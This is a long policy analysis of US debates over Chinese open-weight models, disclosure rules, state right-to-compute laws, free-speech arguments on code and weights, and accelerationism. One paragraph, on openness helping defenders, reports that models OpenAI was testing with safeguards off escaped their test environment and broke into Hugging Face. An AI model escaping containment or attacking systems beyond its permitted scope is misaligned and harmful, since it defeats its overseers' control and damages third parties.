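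These positions can be reconciled, because a company can seek restrictions on Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that nobody in Washington was pushing for a ban on open weights. But to a start-up that relied on the best open models, a ban on the Chinese ones would have felt much the same as a ban on all of them.

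### The letter of July 24

Open developers and their allies replied on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and organizations signed at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla signed this letter too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

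The signers first made an economic argument for open weights. A hospital or small company can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and won't lose access if a supplier changes its terms. Several suppliers can offer the same model, which should keep prices down. On safety, the signers argued that closed models can also fail or leak, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

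They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They wrote that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is an important concession from companies that publish weights, because it confirms the factual basis of the case for regulating them. They still asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

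The letter contains no objection to compute thresholds or chip controls. The signers asked for wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and tools. Permission to publish a large model is of little use to a laboratory that can't afford to train one. The request also suits the companies that sell compute, and it is hard to reconcile with the free-market view that government should leave computing alone.

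Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but joined over the following weekend. Amazon had signed by August 2, and Anthropic never signed. The list reached 77 names by July 28, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Willison (2026) counted 235 on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*, and a day later Microsoft's posting of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gave the total as more than 270.

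Such a long list of signers shows that the industry disliked the idea of a ban, but it is poor evidence that open models are safe. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described the signers' commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and wants customers other than the big laboratories, which have begun to design their own chips. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones. Forlini guessed that OpenAI feared giving the government power to decide which models a company may offer.

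### Anthropic's position and Techdirt's charge

Anthropic responded on July 27 with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American companies from using Chinese ones, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three measures instead.

Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling. He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to reproduce its answers. Distillation takes much less compute than learning the same abilities from scratch, so Amodei regards it as a partial way around the chip controls. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker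 models such as those from start-ups and universities.

Two days later Mike Masnick responded on the technology site Techdirt with *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The rest of the headline was the charge that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Masnick noted that Anthropic had never released an open model. He also thought it hypocritical for a company that had paid a large settlement over pirated books to complain that others were learning from its output.

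Amodei's measures would not outlaw open models, so the charge is too strong if that is what it means. American developers could still buy chips, train models, test them and publish the weights. Ordinary distillation would also still be allowed, since Amodei objected only to industrial distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, made a similar distinction. So did the signers of the July 24 letter, who defended distillation as a technique but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern.

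Mandatory testing could come closer to a ban, depending on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei left open. If testers find that a model can design a dangerous virus, a closed company can add filters, monitor its users and ask the testers to judge the system as customers will use it. An open developer can add the same filters, but the testers should assume that someone will remove them. A closed model could therefore pass a test that an equally capable open model fails. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on training methods meant to make open models safer, and reliable methods of this kind would narrow the gap.

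Masnick has a stronger point about the supply of good open models, because the best ones came from Chinese companies that needed American chips and, officials alleged, the outputs of American models. In October Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation and said they had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99% (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the two measures together were delaying flagship releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Anyone may still download the model when it comes out, but they have to wait longer for it, which was a foreseeable result of what Amodei proposed.

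How much distillation contributed to K3's performance is uncertain. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, while Masnick's contacts doubted that Fable had been available long enough for that. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had no obvious reason to flatter a rival, thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

### From a ban to disclosure

The administration backed off. According to the New York Times account in The Decoder, senior officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive. In August the White House completed a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Its text states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What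 Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The objection to restricting open weights therefore seems to have changed policy, with help from very large companies. The timing also helped, since Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September and few people expected harsh measures before then.

Congress took up narrower proposals. A House bill introduced on October 1 would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would place the same restrictions on the Pentagon and extend them to "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, distilling or merging the listed models. An American company that had heavily modified a Chinese model could lose government customers under either measure. Private companies would remain free to use the models.

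On November 20 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the version carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the rule as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the rule had much support. Airbnb, a likely target, replied that it used few Chinese models and ran them only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, also uses a Chinese model.

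The two House committees published their report the same day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the report found that Airbnb's Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also found that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, one of which might take six months to replace. Neither company had paid the developers. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

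A disclosure rule would be lighter than a ban, and because it would apply to the company using a model, it would not leave developers with duties that continue after they publish one. It would still be hard to apply to software built on layers of other software. Cursor's Composer 2 programming model, for instance, is built on a version of Kimi, and a bank whose programmers use Cursor may not know that. The rule seems intended to embarrass the company, and that would be its main effect, since a notice on a website would not make a model any safer.

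### Whether openness helps defenders more

The July 24 signers compared open weights with open-source software, in which many readers find and fix flaws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can yet read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Users also have every reason to install software once a flaw is fixed, but a criminal who likes what an old model will do can keep using it.

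Open models do help defenders in other ways, as they did after an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards off escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried closed frontier models, but the guardrails blocked requests that contained real attack code. They then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, they finished in hours what would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company. Closed laboratories could reduce this advantage by giving vetted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, but a small company may not have that access when it is attacked.

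There is also evidence of harm. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, which makes GLM, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

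Under the marginal-risk test, the Korean case is evidence against open models only if the attacker could not have done as well with a closed model or older tools. The provider of a closed model might have noticed the attack and shut down the account. Investigators could often find out whether openness made a difference. A public record of serious incidents that listed the model used, its safeguards and the attacker's alternatives would do more to settle the dispute than further open letters.

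The damage from publishing a model also depends on timing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. During those months, defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws before everyone else gets comparable tools. Researchers can measure both this gap and how long it takes to make and install fixes. If software makers usually fix serious flaws within the gap, publication does limited damage, but it could do a great deal if hospitals and banks take a year to install the fixes or the gap shrinks to a few weeks.

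Biology may be different, because a head start of a few months would not help defenders much. Amodei argues that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. To test this risk, researchers could give people without expertise an open model with its safeguards removed, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how far each gets on harmless versions of the laboratory work. If the group with the model got much further, that would be a good reason to restrict the model, whatever its benefits to programmers.

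### Whether a ban could work

The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could work because people get weights from sites like Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. The first is right about people who depend on those sites and servers, and the second is right about people who run downloaded copies on their own machines.

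Airbnb and DoorDash would obey a ban on Chinese models because they have lawyers, auditors and a great deal to lose, so a ban could probably reduce American dependence on those models. It would be less likely to stop criminals, because weights are hard to remove from circulation once they are public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

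Hardware is a stronger obstacle than law to running a banned open model, but still a limited one. Beam, an American open model released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would need the memory of seven H100s, far more than a gaming PC has. But anyone can rent a server with eight H100s by the hour, often from a company outside the United States, and smaller models don't need a rented server. A cloud provider that tried to detect a banned model would have to recognize it even after someone had renamed and altered it.

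*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes making access to the American market depend on safety tests. This would pressure a developer that earns money from American customers, but it would have much less effect on one whose customers download its model for free. Some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses, which would give Washington more leverage. A rule against publishing model weights would also invite a free-speech challenge, although Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

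Researchers could test how much a ban achieves using a model that is already public. If the government barred American sites from hosting it, they could count how many copies remained available a month later and check whether attackers used it any less. A control applied before publication would be far more effective, but for Chinese models that decision is up to the developers and Beijing. Amodei accepts that safety testing would need China's agreement to work. Uren noted in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on new open models for its own reasons. Such controls could keep future models from both American companies and criminals, but wouldn't affect models they have already downloaded.

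## The free-market view and the right-to-compute laws

Free-market groups object to regulation at an earlier stage than open developers do. Open developers can accept a duty to test a model before publishing its weights, because that duty ends before release. Free-market groups object even to the test if a company must pass it before offering a product that has hurt nobody.

### Permissionless innovation

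Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of this position. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that government should deal with most problems after they appear. In his view, the law should punish harmful conduct such as fraud, whatever tool the culprit used, and a government that wants to restrict the tool itself must first justify doing so. *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, an early 2025 Pluribus News report, quotes Thierer describing innovators under such a system as "innocent until proven guilty".

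The argument assumes that regulators cannot foresee how people will use a new technology. In 1995 nobody could have listed what people would later do with the web. An agency that licensed websites would probably have been too cautious, because people would have blamed it for every harmful site it approved but hardly noticed the useful ones it rejected. Thierer credits light American regulation in the 1990s for the country's lead over Europe in internet companies. It may well have helped, although the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language.

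Existing law covers a good deal of AI misuse. Barkley and Chinault, who work on policy at the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter technology rules, point out that four federal agencies explained under Biden how long-standing laws apply to automated decisions. For example, a lender that rejects people because of their race breaks the same law whether it uses software or decides by hand.

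Punishing a company after the fact works less well for disasters, because the damage may far exceed what the company can pay. American law licenses nuclear plants in advance partly for this reason. Thierer himself allows for precaution when the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He disagrees with people who want to regulate frontier AI mainly over the requirement that the harm be immediate. They think it may be too late to act by the time the danger is plain.

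Compute rules conflict directly with the principle because they single out people for the power of their machines before anyone has misused them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) extends the objection to export controls, arguing that they should be abandoned because they miss their aims and have serious unintended consequences. It recommends relying more on the companies that provide access to models, since they are often best placed to notice and stop abuse. That is sensible for a model on a company's own servers, but the article also argues that open models should stay available, and a criminal who runs downloaded weights at home has no provider to notice or stop the abuse.

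### Montana's act and the ALEC model

Montana was the first state to turn the principle into law. Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored SB 212, which came out of the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses, drafts model bills for states to copy, and its *Right to Compute Act* has nearly the same wording as SB 212. ALEC probably adapted the Montana act, because the model bill refers to "sections 1 through 7" as the substance of the act, which fits Montana's numbering but not its own.

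The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Its main clause requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

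The act's definitions are very broad. Computational resources include any tool or system, digital or analog, that helps people to process, store or transmit information, such as a data center, a phone or an encryption program. Government actions include state and local laws, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices that restrict the common or intended use of a resource by its owner or the owner's "invitees". A cloud customer could plausibly count as an invitee, so the act may protect a student who rents a chip by the hour. A rule that only required a company to report its training compute might fall outside the act, since reporting does not obviously restrict how the company uses its computers.

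Lawyers call the test strict scrutiny, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes it as the highest standard of review that courts use. Judges normally reserve it for laws that, for example, censor speech for its content or treat people differently by race. The government must have an exceptionally important purpose and must show that a milder measure would not achieve it. Ordinary business regulation faces the easiest test, under which judges uphold a law if legislators could reasonably have thought it would help. The act moves rules about computing from that test to strict scrutiny.

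A phrase in the main clause could undo much of this, because it describes the restrictions covered as ones that infringe citizens' "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A company would argue that every restriction on computing infringes those rights by definition. A town could reply that the company must first prove a violation of one of them. If so, the act would add little to what the constitution already protects.

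The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- getting critical infrastructure that an AI system controls to have a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that data centers create

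A government may argue for other interests too. Even for these four, it would still have to keep the measure narrow.

The act also imposes one duty. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, like a power plant, must develop a "reasonable" risk-management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The duty is light because the operator may write the policy after the system is already running, nobody has to approve it, and the act contains no penalty for failing to write one. The duty also applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define.

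An earlier draft in the Montana Legislature would have required operators to be able to disable the AI, and would have let the government restrict computing only for compelling interests in public health or safety. Legislators dropped both requirements. ALEC's model leaves out the infrastructure duty, although it still lists such a policy as a compelling interest.

Neither text overrides federal law, and no state law could. The act therefore cannot affect export controls, the main compute rules now in force in the United States. It also cannot affect the laws of California and New York.

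### Three cases under the test

Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family that is not allowed to run a powerful home server without special approval. Suppose a Montana city required a permit for any home computer that can perform more than 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of one H100. The permit requirement is a government action, the server is a computational resource, and running a language model at home is lawful. The city could hardly argue that running it without the permit is unlawful, because that argument would justify any restriction. A general worry about AI would not be a compelling interest. Fire safety might be, since a server with eight H100s can draw about ten kilowatts, several times what an ordinary household circuit carries. But a wiring rule for all high-power appliances would address that risk, so the family should win.

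The act is most attractive here, but the case is hypothetical. Barkley and Chinault concede that the computing thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047 were meant for only the largest developers, but they cite the bill as a step in this direction and worry about the precedent.

A town that refuses a zoning permit for a data center is a more likely case. Its lawyer would first argue that the refusal restricts land use and that the company can run the same chips elsewhere. If the judge disagreed, the town could turn to the nuisance exception. In common law, a nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with the neighbors' use of their property. Constant noise or diesel fumes could qualify, but two other common objections from residents, higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland, usually would not. Even with a noise problem, the town would have to explain why a decibel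 limit or a greater distance from houses would not have been enough. An outright refusal would therefore be risky and a noise limit fairly safe, and a small town might approve the project because it can't afford the lawsuit.

The third case is a cap on a large laboratory's compute, like the one proposed in California's SB 27. If a Montana agency imposed one under a general power to protect public safety, the test would apply, because the cap restricts how a company uses machines it owns. The agency would probably lose. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the agency would struggle to prove that the cap was "demonstrably necessary", because much of the evidence about future systems consists of forecasts and laboratory tests. The company would also propose safety testing as a milder alternative.

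### What an ordinary statute can bind

The result would be different if the legislature passed the cap itself. The Montana act covers "any law" by any branch of state government, but one ordinary statute does not outrank another. Legislators could exempt the cap from the act in one sentence. Even if they didn't, courts usually follow the later and more specific statute when two conflict. The finding that the constitution already contains a right to compute does not change this, because courts decide what the constitution means.

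In practice the act mostly restrains agencies and towns. The Montana Legislature placed it in a chapter of the state code titled "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property". As amended by a House committee, Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a similar bill, would bind state agencies and local governments, but it specifies that "state agency" does not include the legislature. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), by a group that defends local powers, therefore treats these bills as a form of preemption, which seems fair. The right is much weaker than freedom of speech, to which sponsors compare it, because the legislature can set it aside whenever it likes.

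Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also warn that the laws could mainly benefit large corporations. But Keith Ammon, the New Hampshire Republican behind that state's bills, told Pluribus News that regulation would leave "three giant companies controlling the whole space". The bills protect both hobbyists and large companies, but a company planning a billion-dollar data center has more reason and more money to sue a town.

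The approach comes partly from earlier laws protecting cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run computers day and night to earn new coins, and noise from the cooling fans led some neighbors to demand local restrictions. In 2023 Zolnikov won passage of Montana's SB 178, which MultiState calls the country's first "right to mine" law. It protected miners from "undue discrimination or requirements". Arkansas passed a similar law the same year, but after residents complained about the noise, legislators voted in 2024 to restore much of local governments' power over the mines and to require noise controls.

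Sponsors answer that the principle is worth stating even though a later legislature can depart from it. Barkley and Chinault argue that a right people take for granted needs to be stated plainly once a new technology becomes a target, and that a written rule gives courts, agencies and future lawmakers a baseline. In a post supporting New Hampshire's bill, ALEC argued that the bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

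The reply has a good precedent in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, an ordinary statute that also imposes strict scrutiny. That law has been decisive in important cases, including the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling that some employers need not pay for contraception that they object to on religious grounds. But Montana's act lacks two of its provisions. One applies the federal law to later federal statutes unless they expressly exclude it, and the other lets a person raise it in court as a claim or a defense. A company could still ask a Montana judge to declare a town's ordinance invalid because it conflicts with state law. As a limit on the legislature, the act is mainly a reminder, although it could influence how judges read an ambiguous statute.

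### Bills in other states

Ammon's CACR 6, a proposed amendment to the New Hampshire constitution, would have bound the state's legislators. It provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The text, on New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), also barred "discriminatory rates", which may reflect miners' disputes over electricity prices. Voters would have decided on the amendment in November 2026, but a committee voted 17 to 0 against it and the House killed it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*.

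Ammon's ordinary bill, HB 1124, did better in the same chamber. It used the Montana test, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported it in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). Reason Foundation argued in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) that it would give innovators a way to challenge burdensome rules. According to New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), a House committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11. Two months later the Senate sent it to "interim study", which ended its chances that year.

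Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 public submissions against the bill, 11 for it and one neutral. People who write to a legislature are rarely a representative sample of the state, but these submissions show no sign of popular demand for a right to compute.

According to the witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, eight witnesses supported Ohio's right-to-compute bill, including the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, and one, from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, opposed it. The committee approved an amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not voted on it by August, and the committee held no further hearing before late November. The bill expires with the two-year session at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

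South Carolina's H 4657 copies Montana's act closely, including the infrastructure duty and a reference to an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. Ohio's bill repeats the same reference. The South Carolina bill, the General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), went to a committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) showed no further step by June, after the regular session had ended. LSSC also lists Virginia's HB 1521 as a right-to-compute bill, but did not count it among those advancing in late April. A similar measure in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo. Barkley and Chinault surveyed the states in spring 2026 and listed only Montana as having such a law in force.

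### Code as speech

A Montana statute can't restrain Congress or another state, but the federal Constitution can, so opponents of compute rules also rely on the First Amendment. Schmauch says "Computation is speech" in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a press release from Montana's Senate Republicans. In a March 2026 email, Ammon similarly compared logic gates, the basic parts of a computer, to the letters of the alphabet. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*, a reprint of a New Hampshire Bulletin story, quotes the email. Courts have not gone nearly that far in treating computation as speech.

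The main precedents come from the fight over encryption exports in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code (the text programmers read and write) of an encryption program he had written. Federal officials told him he needed an export license. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens and that judges view with particular suspicion. But the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

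Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said the government may also consider what the code does when it runs. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules, so Junger did not win the right to publish under the old ones. The next year a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at the program's function.

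These cases suggest that a restriction on publishing code usually has to pass intermediate scrutiny if it aims at the code's function. Many laws survive this test, which a law passes if it serves an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than that purpose requires.

### Weights, outputs and compute

Model weights are a harder First Amendment case than source code because programmers do not write the individual numbers and can't read a model's ideas from them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct machines. An opposing Lawfare article argued that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to strict scrutiny as "pure speech", though it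 called the point contestable.

A digital photograph is also a file of numbers that nobody reads directly, yet courts treat photographs as expression, so Rozenshtein's distinction can't depend only on whether people can read the file. A better distinction is that someone chose what the photograph shows, while nobody may have chosen a model's answers. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, develops this argument. A chatbot can produce opinions that neither its maker nor its user has held, so Salib concludes that no protected speaker is communicating them. He still accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection against rules on tools that help people speak.

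In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom takes the other side. He argues that AI speech is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers AI may give. The reader's rights are probably the strongest support for this view. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and it based its ruling on the recipients' rights, not the foreign authors'. The same reasoning would make it easy to strike down a law that forbade chatbots to criticize the president, whoever or whatever the speaker was.

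Restrictions on releasing a model fall between these positions. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet it still classes restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. The concession is notable because Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tighter control of AI.

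Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there. An AI licensing law could include the same protections with modest added effort, except that a court might need much longer to understand a model than to watch a film.

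The legal literature is mostly about outputs and weights, and compute rules are less directly connected to speech. A court would probably treat a compute threshold as content-neutral because it applies regardless of what the model will output. Reporting rules also have a reasonable chance of being upheld because they require only facts and leave the company free to train, although a court could object if the required report included the company's opinions on disputed subjects.

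A compute cap is legally riskier. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The tax did not depend on what the papers printed, but it singled out the press, and because the first $100,000 of supplies was exempt, only a handful of large publishers paid it. A capped laboratory could argue that it needs compute as a newspaper needs ink and paper, and that the state has also singled out a few companies. The state could answer that Minnesota wanted only revenue, which it could have raised by taxing all businesses, while a cap addresses a danger that only the largest AI developers create. Even here, much would depend on the evidence about AI risk, since the state's answer seems stronger the better it can show that the danger is real.

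## The accelerationist and industry view, and the charge of regulatory capture

Free-market groups oppose compute rules because they think people are entitled to use their machines as they like, while accelerationists do so because they expect AI to do so much good that delaying it is a serious harm.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name mocked effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and often worry that AI could wipe out humanity. Jezos said the founders had decided to "troll them a bit", in a discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to wiki.neonvagabond.xyz's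 *Effective accelerationism*. Verdon had by then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips, so he had a commercial interest in keeping AI hardware unrestricted.

The founders set out their theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted in July 2022. They start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy, and that life and intelligence result from this tendency. They see markets as continuing the process on a larger scale by moving resources to the organizations that use them best. The founders want to speed all this up, and they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the future civilization they hope for might consist of machines.

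That conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because the fact that something tends to happen in nature is no reason to help it happen. A commenter on the post gave the hypothetical example of a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the patient's decay would feed the ecosystem.

The founders' argument about government is better. They say that regulators use crude models of an economy they mostly can't see, that rules suppress the variety an economy needs to adapt, and that a hierarchy has no protection against corruption at the top. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in the 1940s. But the argument depends on failed experiments being small enough for everyone else to learn from. This is true of bankrupt companies, which new ones can replace, but not of an engineered virus that kills a population.

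Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience with two essays in 2023. The second listed Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but unlike the movement's founders, Andreessen is not interested in machine successors. The first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), described AI as math and code that people own and control, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

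### Lives, rivals and central control

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that letting people die by holding it back is "a form of murder". The argument deserves an answer despite the rhetoric. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year late would mean six million more deaths. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, the public would bear most of the loss from a delay.

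The same arithmetic can favor delay. Six million people are less than a tenth of one percent of everyone alive, so a year's delay would save lives overall if it cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Andreessen calls the idea of extinction by AI a category error. Most of the dispute is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would make it less likely.

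People could get more out of existing models even if progress at the frontier slowed. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a conference in September 2026 that companies use perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. A company can also report its training compute without delaying the training. The argument that delaying AI would lead to lost lives is therefore a reason to be wary of compute caps, but it has almost no force against reporting thresholds.

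Accelerationists add that rivals will not wait. Andreessen's first essay ended by calling Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, because Beijing would use it for authoritarian control. If China is close behind, an American slowdown gives away the lead and may not make anyone safer. This is a good objection to one country acting alone, but it also supports export controls, which slow the rival directly, and an international agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman drew the latter conclusion in September 2026, when he said in a post that his company would need the government's help with international coordination, as quoted by Boak (2026) in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

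The accelerationists' most political argument is that central control of compute would be more dangerous than AI. To enforce a limit on computing power, officials must know who has the chips and be able to stop them. They could use that power to reward friends and silence critics, and a later, worse government would inherit it. In a December 2024 interview, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him that AI would belong to two or three large companies working closely with the government, and that there was no point in funding start-ups. That is one side's account of a private meeting, and Biden's order asked companies for reports, not for permission to train. But a licensing system or a cap would give officials much of the power Andreessen fears, and anyone who proposes one should explain who could overrule those officials.

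### Little Tech

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz turned this outlook into a political program, *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to back politicians of either party who agreed. Their firm, a16z, says it built its policy operation because established companies invoke public protection to shut out challengers. In an essay on what it calls the precautionary empire, a16z complained of "a well-funded effort to tilt the playing field against upstarts". The firm wants government to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, presented the program in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* as a way to let start-ups experiment without strengthening the largest companies.

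"Little" is a poor description of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which manages tens of billions of dollars. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Marc Andreessen had been an early investor in Facebook and a member of its board. In November 2024 the firm and the leaders of Microsoft, a much larger company, issued a statement called *AI for Startups* that asked regulators to protect open-source AI. Start-ups have their own interest in such protection, since many can't afford to train a large model and depend on free ones, but big companies also find it convenient to make the same case.

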